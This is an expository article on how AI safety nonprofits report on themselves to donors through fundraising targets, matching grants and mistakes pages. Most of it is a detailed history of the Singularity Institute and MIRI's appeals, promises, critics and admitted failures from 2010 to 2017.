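# Annual reviews, fundraising posts and anniversary accounts of AI safety organizations

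## What these documents are and what pressures act on them

AI safety organizations are nonprofits and university centres that work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Most depend on donations and grants, and most publish accounts of what they did in a year, what it cost, what they plan next and, fairly often, what went wrong. The oldest organization dates from 2000, so these accounts now span about 25 years.

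The accounts take several forms. An annual review is an organization's published account of a year or more of its work. A fundraiser is a time-limited public appeal for donations, usually with a target and a deadline. In a strategy update, staff announce a change of plan and often explain why they dropped the old one. Anniversary letters look back over a longer period, and a few organizations keep a public list of mistakes, a web page they add to over the years. Any of these can also be a retrospective, in which an organization or its staff later judge their own earlier work. In practice the forms overlap. Balsa Research, a small policy group that works on American shipping law, published its account of 2026 as an "Update and Fundraising Letter", which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in full in *Giving Tuesday*.

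Readers want different things from these texts. Small donors want to know whether their money will do any good. Large funders want that too, but they can ask for budgets and private briefings. Recruits are deciding whether to spend years working there, and critics are looking for unfulfilled promises. A frank paragraph about a failed project may win over critics but also deter recruits.

Large funders are also few, and their wealth rises and falls together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, listed the OpenAI Foundation, the technology founders Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and employees of the leading AI companies, and suspected that the two founders' wealth also depends heavily on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from a single funder, Coefficient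 Giving. An organization can therefore run short of money for reasons unrelated to its work, and it still has to write an appeal that makes the work sound worth funding.

| Organization | What it is |
|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), until 2013 the Singularity Institute | Did technical research on safe smarter-than-human AI until about 2022; now warns the public and governments about it |
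| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the discussion forum LessWrong and the event venue Lighthaven |
| 80,000 Hours | Advises people on careers that address large global problems |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Research centre at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Research institute on AI policy, originally at Oxford |
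| Epoch AI | Research group that collects data on trends in AI |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Studies how to avoid outcomes with extreme suffering, including from conflict between AI systems |
| Coefficient Giving, until 2025 Open Philanthropy | Large grantmaker that began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell |

### Targets and reserves

A fundraising target usually depends on how many years of reserves the organization wants, though it reads like a statement of need. Reserves, or runway, are money in hand, often stated as the months or years of spending they would cover. To compute the target, the organization multiplies the years of reserves it wants by its forecast yearly spending, then subtracts what it expects to hold at the deadline without further donations.

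target = (years of reserves wanted × planned yearly spending) − expected reserves

MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million because it expected to have $10 million and wanted $16 million in reserves, enough for two years at $8 million a year.

Two of the three inputs, planned spending and the number of years to be funded, are choices. With a two-year goal, each extra million of planned yearly spending adds two million to the target, and aiming for three years instead of two adds a full year's budget. An organization that misses its target seldom has to close. With $10 million in the bank and spending of $8 million a year, it could describe itself as $6 million short of a two-year goal or as able to pay everyone for fifteen months. Spending forecasts can also be too low, and 80,000 Hours later listed an underestimate of its own spending among its mistakes.

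Balsa based its fundraising targets on the cost of new hires. In a typical year it takes in about $100,000. It told donors that $250,000 would keep it running much as it was and pay for an editor, while $650,000 would let it grow as fast as it thought realistic. It estimated about $150,000 for each of two analysts, $80,000 for a part-time legislative drafter and $40,000 for the editor. The analysts and drafter together come to about $380,000, nearly all of the $400,000 difference between the two targets. Donors can check a target like this a year later by counting the staff, but it is harder to hold an organization to a reserves target, since meeting it may change only the organization's bank balance.

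### Do matching grants add money?

Many appeals come with a matching grant, money that a large donor promises to give in proportion to what others give, up to a limit. "Double your gift" combines two claims. Economists have tested the first, that the offer makes small donors give more. For the second, that the small donors' gifts make the large donor give more, there is mostly argument and little testing.

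*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested matching gifts in a real fundraising appeal. In August 2005, a liberal American civil liberties nonprofit mailed a four-page letter about Supreme Court nominations to 50,083 past donors. Karlan and List randomly assigned 16,687 of them to a control group. The other 33,396 got the same letter with an extra paragraph announcing that a fellow member would match their gift, and a reply card with the terms in bold. Within the match group, the terms also varied at random: the ratio ($1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given), the ceiling on the match ($25,000, $50,000, $100,000 or unstated) and the size of the gift in the worked example. Karlan and List then counted the donations that came in over the next month.

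| | No match | Any match | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recipients who gave | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Raised per letter, without the match money | $0.81 | $0.97 | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| Average gift among those who gave | $45.54 | $43.87 | $45.14 | $45.34 | $41.25 |

The offer of a match raised revenue per letter by 19 percent and the chance of a gift by 22 percent. Higher match ratios had no detectable additional effect, contrary to the firm belief of fundraising consultants, and neither the maximum size of the match nor the example gift amount made a meaningful difference. The average gift did not grow, so the gain came from extra donors. The gain was modest in absolute terms, as the match letters brought in $32,294, roughly $5,100 more than the same number of letters would have raised at the control group's rate. Nearly all of the effect came from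 states that George W. Bush had carried in 2004, where revenue per letter rose by 55 percent, while it hardly changed in the other states.

It is unclear how far this carries over to an AI safety fundraiser. The recipients had all given before, the study left out people who had ever given more than $1,000, and about 98% of recipients ignored the letter. Someone who reads a long post about a nonprofit's research plans is a different kind of potential donor. In a follow-up, *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) used two mailings to nearly 20,000 past donors of a charity and found only weak evidence that matching worked. Some versions of the offer did harm, such as a match ratio below one to one paired with a high example gift of $75.

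Instead of offering a match, a large donor can give without conditions and have the charity announce the gift, which fundraisers call seed money. Karlan and List describe an earlier experiment with 3,000 letters to Sierra Club supporters in which seed money did well and a one-to-one match did less well, though the estimates were too rough to be conclusive. They also cite an experiment by the economist Stephan Meier in which Zurich students who had received a match gave less in the long run than the control group. If announcing a gift is enough to persuade other donors, there needs to be some other reason to make it conditional on their giving.

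GiveWell, an American evaluator that recommends global health charities, challenged the second claim in December 2011. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving* that GiveWell could easily have offered a match that season, because donors were already planning six-figure gifts and would have agreed to call them matching funds. But those donors were going to give anyway, so a promise to double anyone's donation would have been false. Karnofsky called this illusory matching and guessed that it was the norm.

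Karnofsky allowed for two honest kinds of donation matching. In coordination matching, a funder wants a particular project to happen and will pay part of the cost only if others cover all the rest, so a small gift does not quite bring in an equal sum. In influence matching, the funder will withhold the money unless others give. This doubles the gift in the short run, but it may pull donors toward a weaker charity, and it rewards funders for turning unconditional gifts into conditional ones. Karnofsky advised donors to pick the best charity and ignore the match.

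Commenters disagreed. One argued that an influence matcher pays exactly in proportion to how well the influence works, so nobody is cheated. Another, who sets up such challenges, reported giving more than planned whenever they succeed. Guy Srinivasan, who had put up part of the match for a $125,000 summer drive by the Singularity Institute, made his condition credible by declaring that any unmatched money would go to partying. Karnofsky replied that this sounded like extortion, and that donors would do better to commit in advance to not responding. His reply is fair as a policy for donors collectively, but it is less useful to an individual donor facing that offer.

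In 2020 GiveWell relaxed its practice on donation matching and began to run regular campaigns, though its view of most matches did not change. In a trial in late 2019, four donors had put up $250,000, and 740 new donors had matched all of it. For the regular campaigns, staff planned to compare a matching donor's past giving with what they expected the donor to give that year, accept only money the donor would not otherwise have given, and return whatever went unmatched. They conceded that they could not be certain what a donor would otherwise have given, and that checking would get harder because donors might learn to hold gifts back for the next campaign.

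Jeff Kaufman, a donor who writes about effective giving and whose wife sat on GiveWell's board, argued in *GiveWell donation matching* that donors did not realize how much weaker GiveWell's vetting of matches was than its vetting of charities. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, he judges a match by what the funder would otherwise have done with the money. His scale runs from funders who ignore the small gift, or even cancel it out, to funders who would have spent the money on something the small donor values much less. This is the useful test for AI safety appeals. The matching grant in MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was conditional on donations, but such a condition determines only whether MIRI gets the money. If the funder would otherwise have given it to another safety group, then for a donor who cares about the whole field, the match has only moved money within it.

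### Admitting failure

People who report on their own work choose what to include, and the need for money gives them a reason to favor what makes them look good. An article in the Global Policy Forum archive described aid organizations keeping uncomfortable knowledge about their projects away from their marketing departments, and quoted the veteran aid worker Ian Smillie: "donors demand results and punish failure". This is testimony from within the aid sector, not a measurement. But it is easy to find AI safety groups reporting on their own work to potential donors. Gates (2026) assembled a joint appeal for several campaigning groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Most of the groups wrote their own summaries, and Gates told readers that nobody had independently verified the claims.

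Engineers Without Borders Canada, an aid charity, tried the opposite. It published its first Failure Report in 2008 and another every year after that, in which staff and volunteers described what had gone wrong under their own names. One contributor wrote about a $50,000 school computer lab. Returning six months after leaving, the contributor found that thieves had taken three of the ten computers, ants had ruined two, viruses had disabled two more, and the three that still worked were locked in the principal's office, unused. In 2011 the charity opened a website called Admitting Failure. According to developmenteducation.ie, other aid organizations could post their own flawed ventures there.

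An organization can publish a failure without learning from it. Engineers Without Borders Canada's *2012 EWB Failure Report* (2012) included a story by a member, Alix Krahn, titled "Failure to Learn from the Failure Report". The series continued, and the organization's *2017 Failure Report* (2018) still collected contributions from staff and outside partners.

GiveWell took up the practice less willingly. In December 2007, Karnofsky and his co-founder Elie Hassenfeld promoted their new organization in blog comments without saying who they were, and in some cases deliberately hid their identities. In a public apology, GiveWell (2007) admitted to what it called "astroturfing", or faking grassroots support. The founders wrote to every existing donor, and the board announced penalties and released audio of the meeting where it set them. GiveWell included the episode in a list of its shortcomings,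 which it linked from its site's main menu. When LessWrong readers brought up the affair, Karnofsky pointed them to the list.

That list, the best known of its kind, has grown into a page with eleven major issues and some thirty smaller ones. Each entry explains how GiveWell fell short and what it did about it, and later versions date each fix. The current page, updated in November 2025, also explains how staff choose entries. They try to include preventable errors that may have affected decisions, especially errors that might make donors reconsider. They leave out missteps that mainly hurt GiveWell's own productivity or growth.

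Other groups in the effective altruism movement took up the idea of a mistakes page. The movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and much AI safety funding comes from it. 80,000 Hours kept a mistakes page until early 2023. Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* gives an unusually modest reason for having one. It recommends that people look directly at what the group has produced "rather than just taking our word for things".

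*Giving is believing*, a post on the blog Aid Thoughts, credited GiveWell with a decent effort at transparency but suggested that it might be disclosing its failings on such pages for publicity rather than out of modesty. GiveWell's own conduct as a judge of charities lends the suspicion some weight. Its post *Engineers Without Borders earns “Notable” distinction* commended a group GiveWell had never heard of before for "doing the simplest thing guaranteed to improve GiveWell's view of it: disclosing a failure". The post distinguished real failures, such as staff misreading the local culture or nearly losing a funder by offending it, from "quasi-failures" like not raising enough money for a project. A charity loses nothing by admitting that it is short of funds, and the admission may well help it raise more.

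### Three hypotheses and a way to test them

The published record of AI safety organizations can test three ideas about money and candour.

The simplest hypothesis is that organizations exaggerate their claims when they need money. If so, an organization will describe a piece of work more grandly when asking for donations than at other times, and will rate it lower in later retrospectives. A bold claim in an appeal is weak evidence by itself, because researchers are often sincerely hopeful about their research. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing two descriptions of the same work, one from a request for donations and one from elsewhere.

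A second possibility is that organizations are more candid about their failures once their funding is secure. If so, admissions of failure should be more common after large grants or when reserves are high, and absent from urgent appeals. A funder is the extreme case because it has no small donors to lose. In an early post about GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that it was fine to fund a project that might fail, provided that the funder could recognize the failure and discuss it publicly. But secure organizations also tend to be older, which could also explain their candour, since they have more failures to admit and the people responsible may have left.

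The third idea, the reverse of the second, is that candour itself attracts donors in this community. If so, admissions of error should appear in the appeals themselves, near the request for money. Some anecdotes support the idea. Under *Transparency and accountability* (2010), a LessWrong post that criticized the Singularity Institute for lacking both, the post's author promised $2,000 if the institute earned a two-star rating from GiveWell. A monthly donor wrote that a dismissive reply from the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had done more than anything else to make them consider stopping. These are a handful of people on one forum saying what they would do. If they are typical, though, admitting an error is no longer against an organization's interest, and a reader should ask whether the admission had any downside for the organization and whether outsiders already knew, as they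 would with any other claim in an appeal.

The first and third ideas can both be true of the same letter. An organization may exaggerate in one paragraph because it needs money, and gain readers' sympathy in the next by admitting a mistake.

Testing any of these documents requires the original promise, the organization's next report and a later retrospective, with a note of whether the organization was asking for money each time. GiveWell's mistakes page illustrates the comparison. One entry concerns research on aid programmes that GiveWell had done since 2016 and never published. In a note dated December 2018, GiveWell planned to make progress in 2020. The next update came in September 2023, when GiveWell acknowledged the gap. By November 2025, GiveWell could report that it had published 50 grant pages in eight months, more than in all of 2024. But grant pages explain funding decisions,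 while the original entry was about research on programmes. GiveWell had published 11 reports of that kind, about as many as in the whole previous year. It had made progress, but mostly on grant pages, and a reader would notice this only by going back to the wording of the original entry.

Small edits can also turn an intention into an accomplishment. In the April 2024 version of the page, GiveWell wrote of its unpublished charity reviews that the team "is building into its process additional time for publishing". In the November 2025 version, the team "built" that time into its process. GiveWell seems to have put the whole page into the past tense, and there is no reason to suspect more than tidying. The change is visible only because GiveWell links to its old versions. When an organization overwrites its pages, readers have to find the original promise in an archived copy or a quotation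 from the time. Groups that closed before writing a retrospective are missing from the comparison altogether, which probably makes the surviving record look more candid than the field has been.

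## The Singularity Institute's appeals and their first outside critic, 2010 to 2013

The Singularity Institute, later MIRI, took its name from the idea that technological change will become explosive once machines are more intelligent than people. It began in 2000, with Yudkowsky as its main researcher. It studied what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI more intelligent than humans that would still act in humanity's interest. Its most public activities were LessWrong and the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that started in 2006.

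By 2011 the institute was asking the public for money about twice a year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans provided the matching funds for the Tallinn-Evans challenge in the winter of 2010–11. Later appeals, from MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) to the summer drive of 2013, were much alike.

| Appeal | Target | One-to-one match | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
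| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | Yes | August 31, 2011 |
| Winter 2011 | $100,000 | None mentioned | January 20, 2012 |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | Yes | July 31, 2012 |
| Winter 2012 | $115,000 | Yes | January 5, 2013, later January 20 |
| Summer 2013 | $200,000 | Yes | August 15, 2013 |

All four matched appeals offered readers a chance to "double your impact". Eight people put up the match for winter 2012, and six of them had also backed the summer 2011 match, so this was a small circle of regular supporters. The institute did not explain what the eight would do with any of their money that went unmatched. The winter drive was also slow to reach its target. It was due to close on January 5, but MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) gave the deadline as January 20 and the total so far as $93,000, about 80 percent of the target.

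### Staff, pay and donors in early 2011

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, though he planned to learn more and to attend that year's Summit. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and published the notes after Murray and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, corrected them.

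Karnofsky's published notes are the best account of the institute's finances at the time, though the figures are rough. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey about $50,000 and researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half of the total.

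*SIAI An Examination* (2011), a donor's review of the institute's tax filings, found the same pattern in earlier years, with Thiel and two others giving $323,000 in 2007. The donor had expected a broad base of small gifts and admitted to having been "out to lunch" on that. The institute's assets would not have covered a year of spending, and the donor advised it to build a year's reserves. The donor still decided to give, partly because the Summit was covering its costs.

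Karnofsky asked whether the institute would do more if it had substantially more money. The answer, with some qualifications, was "At the moment, we don't have immediate plans for more funding". Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition, which would need money. The institute was also thinking about better living and working quarters. A project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but the groundwork and the team did not exist yet. Five months later the institute opened its $125,000 summer challenge.

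Karnofsky also told the institute that he saw few impressive achievements, such as patents, commercial products or well-regarded publications. Its representatives replied that it had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had started a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem. They were also wary of publishing or selling anything that might help others build dangerous AI. Karnofsky thought people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to make something useful and harmless along the way, such as translation software. In May he put similar doubts to Tallinn. According to GiveWell's published record (2011), Tallinn valued the Summit but wanted more research on practical safety tools, and granted that their exact value was hard to assess.

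### What the institute promised for 2012

In its summer 2011 appeal, the institute described the previous year and a half as its biggest ever and called its Rationality Minicamp, a short course in clear thinking, "wildly successful". A LessWrong reader asked for evidence beyond the institute's word and a few participants' impressions, and wondered how anyone would find out if the camp had failed. In the winter appeal, the institute dropped "wildly successful" and described the camp only as "one-week".

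Louie Helm (2011) posted that winter appeal, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, on LessWrong. Helm had helped to fund the summer match and had since joined the staff as director of development. The list of accomplishments for 2011 began with a Summit in New York that drew more than 900 people and a smaller one in Salt Lake City. It went on to include the minicamp and a ten-week "boot camp", a research associates programme with seven members, an FAQ and two websites, and three book chapters and four other papers. It ended with two projects the institute had begun, a new website and an outline of open research problems. Nearly all the items were activities or publications, which a donor could verify, and the institute did not claim to be any closer to a Friendly AI.

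The appeal also did not mention the institute's bank balance. *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (Anissimov, 2011), a news post from the same month that did not ask for money, put the balance at roughly $500,000 and the yearly payroll at about $350,000. This was almost enough to get through 2012 without hiring more researchers. The most popular reply was the question "What are you doing about FAI?" Luke Muehlhauser, who had just become executive director, answered that the main effort was going into a document on open problems in Friendly AI, so that people elsewhere could work on them.

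That document was one of six things the institute promised for 2012. Readers can check these promises against MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) and the institute's newsletter from the same month.

| Promised in December 2011 | Reported in December 2012 |
|---|---|
| Hold the Summit in San Francisco | Held, after which the institute sold the conference to Singularity University |
| Build a simpler website that includes planning and policy documents | New website launched; documents not mentioned |
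| Publish a document of open research problems | Twelve introductory posts by Yudkowsky; the open problems promised again |
| Add skilled researchers to the associates programme | Four new associates |
| Publish a well-researched case that reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) is the best use of charity | No such document listed, only shorter articles on related questions |
| Diversify funding through targeted grants and a credit card programme | Not mentioned |

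The institute clearly kept two of the six promises. One of those, the Summit, hardly depended on the appeal because the conference generally broke even or made a little money, as a reader pointed out to Helm.

The open problems document was the most important of the six for research, but it was repeatedly delayed. The institute first promised it in the summer of 2011. By mid-2012 Muehlhauser had his own list of open problems, which he cited in arguments with critics. But Yudkowsky was to write the more technical account, which was still only planned in December 2012.

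The institute did not present any of this as a shortfall in its 2012 appeal. It reported that it had achieved most of the goals in its August 2011 strategic plan, a different and longer list, but did not say which goals it had missed. It also reported real additions, including 11 research publications, two new researchers and the launch of CFAR, which had run five workshops.

One of the bolder claims in the 2012 appeal held up. Yudkowsky and three others had spent a week in November on a single problem in Friendly AI, and they estimated that their progress was worth one to three papers. They were judging their own work, and one of them, Mihály Bárász, was also a donor funding the match. But the workshop did lead to a paper, which the institute released in 2013, on how a logical system can assign probabilities to statements about its own truth.

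### "Longer than anybody"

In the summer of 2011 the institute told donors that it had been thinking about safe AI since "long before" the Singularity appeared on the cover of TIME magazine in February. By winter it was making the stronger claim that it had been working on the problem "longer than anybody, a full decade before" the cover.

This is plausible as a claim about organizations, since the other main group in the field, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, dates from 2005. The claim is weaker if it refers to work on the problem, because Yudkowsky set up the institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and came to focus on the dangers over the next few years. Individuals had also seen the problem much earlier. The mathematician Alan Turing, in whose honour the institute gave a prize, had expected machines to take control at some stage.

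The institute's own later statements also undercut the claim. In a July 2012 newsletter, Muehlhauser (2012) told subscribers that Yudkowsky was planning his articles on open problems "after a long hiatus from AI research". In December the institute wrote that it had spent most of the past 12 years building a movement. It was asking for donations on all three occasions, so need for money alone cannot explain the difference. The pitch had changed from 2011, when a long record made a small organization look established, to a year later, when the institute wanted money for research and it helped to say that most of the research was still to come.

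The copy of *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) on MIRI's website today says that "The Machine Intelligence Research Institute" has worked on the problem longer than anybody, although no organization had that name in 2011. The copy on LessWrong keeps "The Singularity Institute", and one line in MIRI's copy still has seven researchers "coordinating with Singularity Institute". MIRI's copy also changes "Singularity FAQ" to "Intelligence Explosion FAQ" and omits an endorsement by Tallinn that closes the LessWrong copy. The winter 2012 appeal has the new name too, so it announces that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will soon be changing its name.

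This looks like a search-and-replace done after the name change, and there is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. But it hides how closely the institute once identified itself with the word "Singularity", and anyone who quotes the page will misquote the original. MIRI sometimes adds notes to old pages, but the appeals have none about the name. MIRI's copy of the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) keeps the original name and has a note above one item warning that the findings of the paper described there rest on a dataset error.

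### Karnofsky's critique and the replies

Helm, the institute's chief fundraiser, clashed with Karnofsky, an outside critic, in the comments under the winter 2011 appeal. A reader had advised donors to look at GiveWell's interview notes first. Muehlhauser answered that the interview was old and that Murray's answers had not represented the institute well. Helm went further, writing that calling it an interview with the institute was "a complete lie", that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself, and that no leader of the institute had seen the notes before publication. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that Vassar and Willey had both sent corrections, which he had included. Helm, who had not checked with his colleagues, then admitted that he had not known any of this.

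On May 11, 2012, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, set out the full case. Some of it concerned theory. He argued, for instance, that the institute had neglected "tool AI", software that would offer answers and plans without acting on them, and that its approach might even make an AI catastrophe more likely. The rest was about the institute as an organization, and here Karnofsky gave several reasons for doubt:

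- It argued its case poorly in public.
- It lacked impressive endorsements.
- It did not test itself against results that outsiders could judge.
- Its staff overrated their own rationality, and were too inclined to hire and listen to people who already agreed with them.
- Its activities had little visible connection with its goal.

He also brought up a 2009 theft of the institute's money. He advised donors to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could give later, instead of giving it to the institute.

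Muehlhauser had seen a draft of the post, and Karnofsky (2012) printed his response at the top. Muehlhauser agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this as a significant mark in the institute's favour, though he still did not recommend the institute. His reaction is direct evidence that admitting faults can impress at least one kind of reader.

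Muehlhauser (2012) answered point by point that summer in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and blamed the time and money it took to write them up. He also agreed that it had few strong endorsements, and said that as far as he knew it had not tried very hard to get them. He rejected worldly success as a measure of rationality but conceded that staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the leaders had frequently been irrational about running the organization. He conceded nothing on tool AI. He wanted quicker tests of the institute's work where possible, but thought commercial products would be a distraction.

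The replies in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* were blunter. Muehlhauser recalled that when he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that the recent improvements could not have happened without more money than in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of the changes had cost very little and others had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky then clarified, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He said that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that donations had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser.

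Yudkowsky's admission was harder to make than Muehlhauser's or Helm's because it was about himself. Muehlhauser and Helm had arrived in September 2011, so an account of earlier incompetence made their own work look better. Muehlhauser also used the admissions to argue for donations, saying that the institute was improving quickly, that further improvements needed money, and that donors did not find this kind of spending exciting. The institute was running its $150,000 summer drive during July. In MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012), it already claimed to have met most of the near-term goals in its plan.

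Even the staff were unsure whether frankness brought in donations. The first commenter under the reply, apparently Muehlhauser, weighed two theories. One was that detailed explanations persuade supporters that a charity can achieve its goals. The other was that supporters give out of general goodwill, and every extra statement gives them one more thing to disagree with. The commenter feared that the second was closer to the truth.

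### The theft

The institute disclosed the theft on its 2009 tax return as a "misappropriation of assets" by a contractor. The sum was $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts and more than the target of the winter 2011 appeal. The return gave few other details, except that the institute was trying to recover the money, and neither winter appeal mentioned the theft.

Most of what outsiders learned came from questions on LessWrong. When *SIAI An Examination* drew attention to the figure in 2011, readers asked how it could have happened, and one suspected the institute of hiding the details out of embarrassment. People familiar with the institute replied that the contractor had needed access to its accounts for the job, that controls on this access had been too weak, and that the institute had pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others. Most of the money was still missing. Board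 members could now monitor the accounts online and reviewed transactions every month, and three of the five members were major recent donors.

A year later Karnofsky complained that the institute had still made no public statement about the theft. Someone present when the board discussed it replied, under Muehlhauser's post, that the board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft and had reported it anyway. Its reasons were to avoid having a secret that others could expose, to be honest with donors, and to stop an embezzler from moving on to the next charity. The institute deserves credit for going to the police, since many charities probably keep quiet. The entry on its tax return is weaker evidence of candour, because American charities have to declare any significant diversion of their assets there.

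The discussion also revealed that no outside accountant audited the institute's books. Muehlhauser said the institute was hiring a bookkeeper to make an audit possible, that all this required donations, and that anyone worried could earmark a gift for it. He ranked finding a free audit at about number 27 on his list of urgent tasks.

### From movement-building to research

In December 2012 the institute announced what it called a profound transition. It had sold the Summit, CFAR had taken over the rationality training, and much more of its money would now go to research. It told donors that it had concentrated for 12 years on building a community of supporters and potential researchers, and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". In its newsletter, the institute described this as moving from "a movement-building phase into a research phase".

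Muehlhauser first gave this account of the past in reply to criticism from Karnofsky, who had asked why the institute's activities had so little to do with its goal. Muehlhauser said that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of exceptional mathematicians, and that the way to get both was to build a movement first. A few months later, the institute opened a fundraising appeal with the same explanation.

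The description of a movement-building phase fits the second half of the period much better than the first, and it makes the institute's work look more deliberate than it was. The institute gave the Summit and LessWrong as its examples of movement-building, but the Summit started in 2006 and LessWrong in 2009. In the early years it paid Yudkowsky grants for AI research, and he worked on Flare. In February 2011 the institute's side had attributed its thin record to changes of direction, without mentioning a plan to build a movement first. In his own comments, Yudkowsky describes alternating between research and writing while others failed to manage the organization.

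The institute also had not met the condition that Muehlhauser set. It told donors that it had enough supporters to find researchers, "if we can afford to hire them", and it was asking for $115,000. Most of the proceeds from selling the Summit went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, but the institute did not state the amount. It thought such a team would need a few million a year, which was much more than it had, and the words "well enough" obscured that gap.

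Still, the institute had changed. In the summer of 2013, Muehlhauser (2013) told donors in *Greetings from the Executive Director* that MIRI, under its new name, had released six research papers since the start of the year. Fundraising had changed less. That October, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed their strategy with Karnofsky, who would later lead Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI was still trying out grant writing "to see if that works", almost two years after it had promised donors to apply for targeted grants. Yudkowsky also still had to describe the open problems in Friendly AI. He said that he needed to do this as quickly as possible, and that the first draft might go on Facebook.

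## MIRI's research promises and the admission of failure, 2013 to 2020

Early in 2014, Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that Yudkowsky had first written up one open problem in a Facebook group, and that other people had turned it into clearer posts for LessWrong. MIRI had also published papers on three more problems during 2013. The document it had promised donors since the summer of 2011 now existed as separate posts and papers.

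Muehlhauser had set three goals for the year's workshops and problem descriptions. He reported that they had turned up people worth hiring, introduced new researchers to the subject and produced concrete results, though less independent work had followed than he had hoped. He estimated that MIRI had published about as much research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous 13 years together. He added that MIRI had never before aimed to publish research, and that if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had done far more before 2013. Outsiders could not check the claim about unpublished work.

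Muehlhauser also corrected the history that the institute had given donors a year earlier, in its winter 2012 appeal, which described 12 years of building a movement. He wrote that Yudkowsky had spent the first few years on research, and that outreach had taken up most of the effort only from about 2006. At the end of 2013, a year after the announced pivot to research, one of MIRI's five full-time employees was a researcher.

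### Targets and grades, 2015 to 2016

Nate Soares, who had used MIRI's reading list to learn enough mathematics for a 2013 workshop, became executive director in 2015. That summer, Soares (2015) gave donors five fundraising targets and explained what reaching each one would fund. MIRI did not offer matching funds, because the large donors who would normally have provided them were giving directly to the appeal.

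- $250,000 would pay for one to three more researchers.
- $500,000 would pay for a core team of ten within a year, and perhaps one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science.
- $1.5 million would let MIRI recruit leading mathematicians from around the world.
- $3 million would also buy better equipment, conferences and longer reserves.
- $6 million would start a second research team with a different approach.

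The drive brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, MIRI's largest total yet and enough to pass the second target, for which it had promised a team of ten. A year later, MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) put the core team at six, up from three, with the type theory post still vacant. In March 2017 MIRI had seven research fellows and expected to reach ten within three or four months. That December it reported that staff turnover had left it with fewer additions than it had budgeted for. MIRI was well over a year late with this promise, but it kept the goal on a public list of unfinished goals, which the Singularity Institute had not done with the goals it missed in 2012.

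In its reviews of 2015 and 2016, MIRI also graded its research, comparing progress in five areas with what it had predicted, on a scale from "limited" through "modest" to "sizable".

| Research area | 2015: predicted / reported | 2016: predicted / reported | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (reasoning about unproved mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner) | modest / sizable | sizable / sizable | weak-to-modest |
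| Decision theory (what makes a choice rational) | modest / modest | modest / modest | modest |
| Vingean reflection (how a system can trust a more capable successor) | modest / modest | limited / modest-to-strong | limited |
| Error tolerance (staying safe despite flaws in the design) | modest / limited | modest / limited | limited |
| Value specification (giving an AI human values) | limited / limited | modest / weak-to-modest | limited |

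Five of the ten reported grades matched the prediction, two were better and three were worse. The three worse grades were all in error tolerance and value specification, the areas most directly about making an AI safe. In error tolerance, MIRI had made little progress in 2015 on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, and it wrote that the problem might be harder than it had thought. MIRI was grading its own work, and a word like "modest" is vague, but readers could look up the papers behind each grade and disagree.

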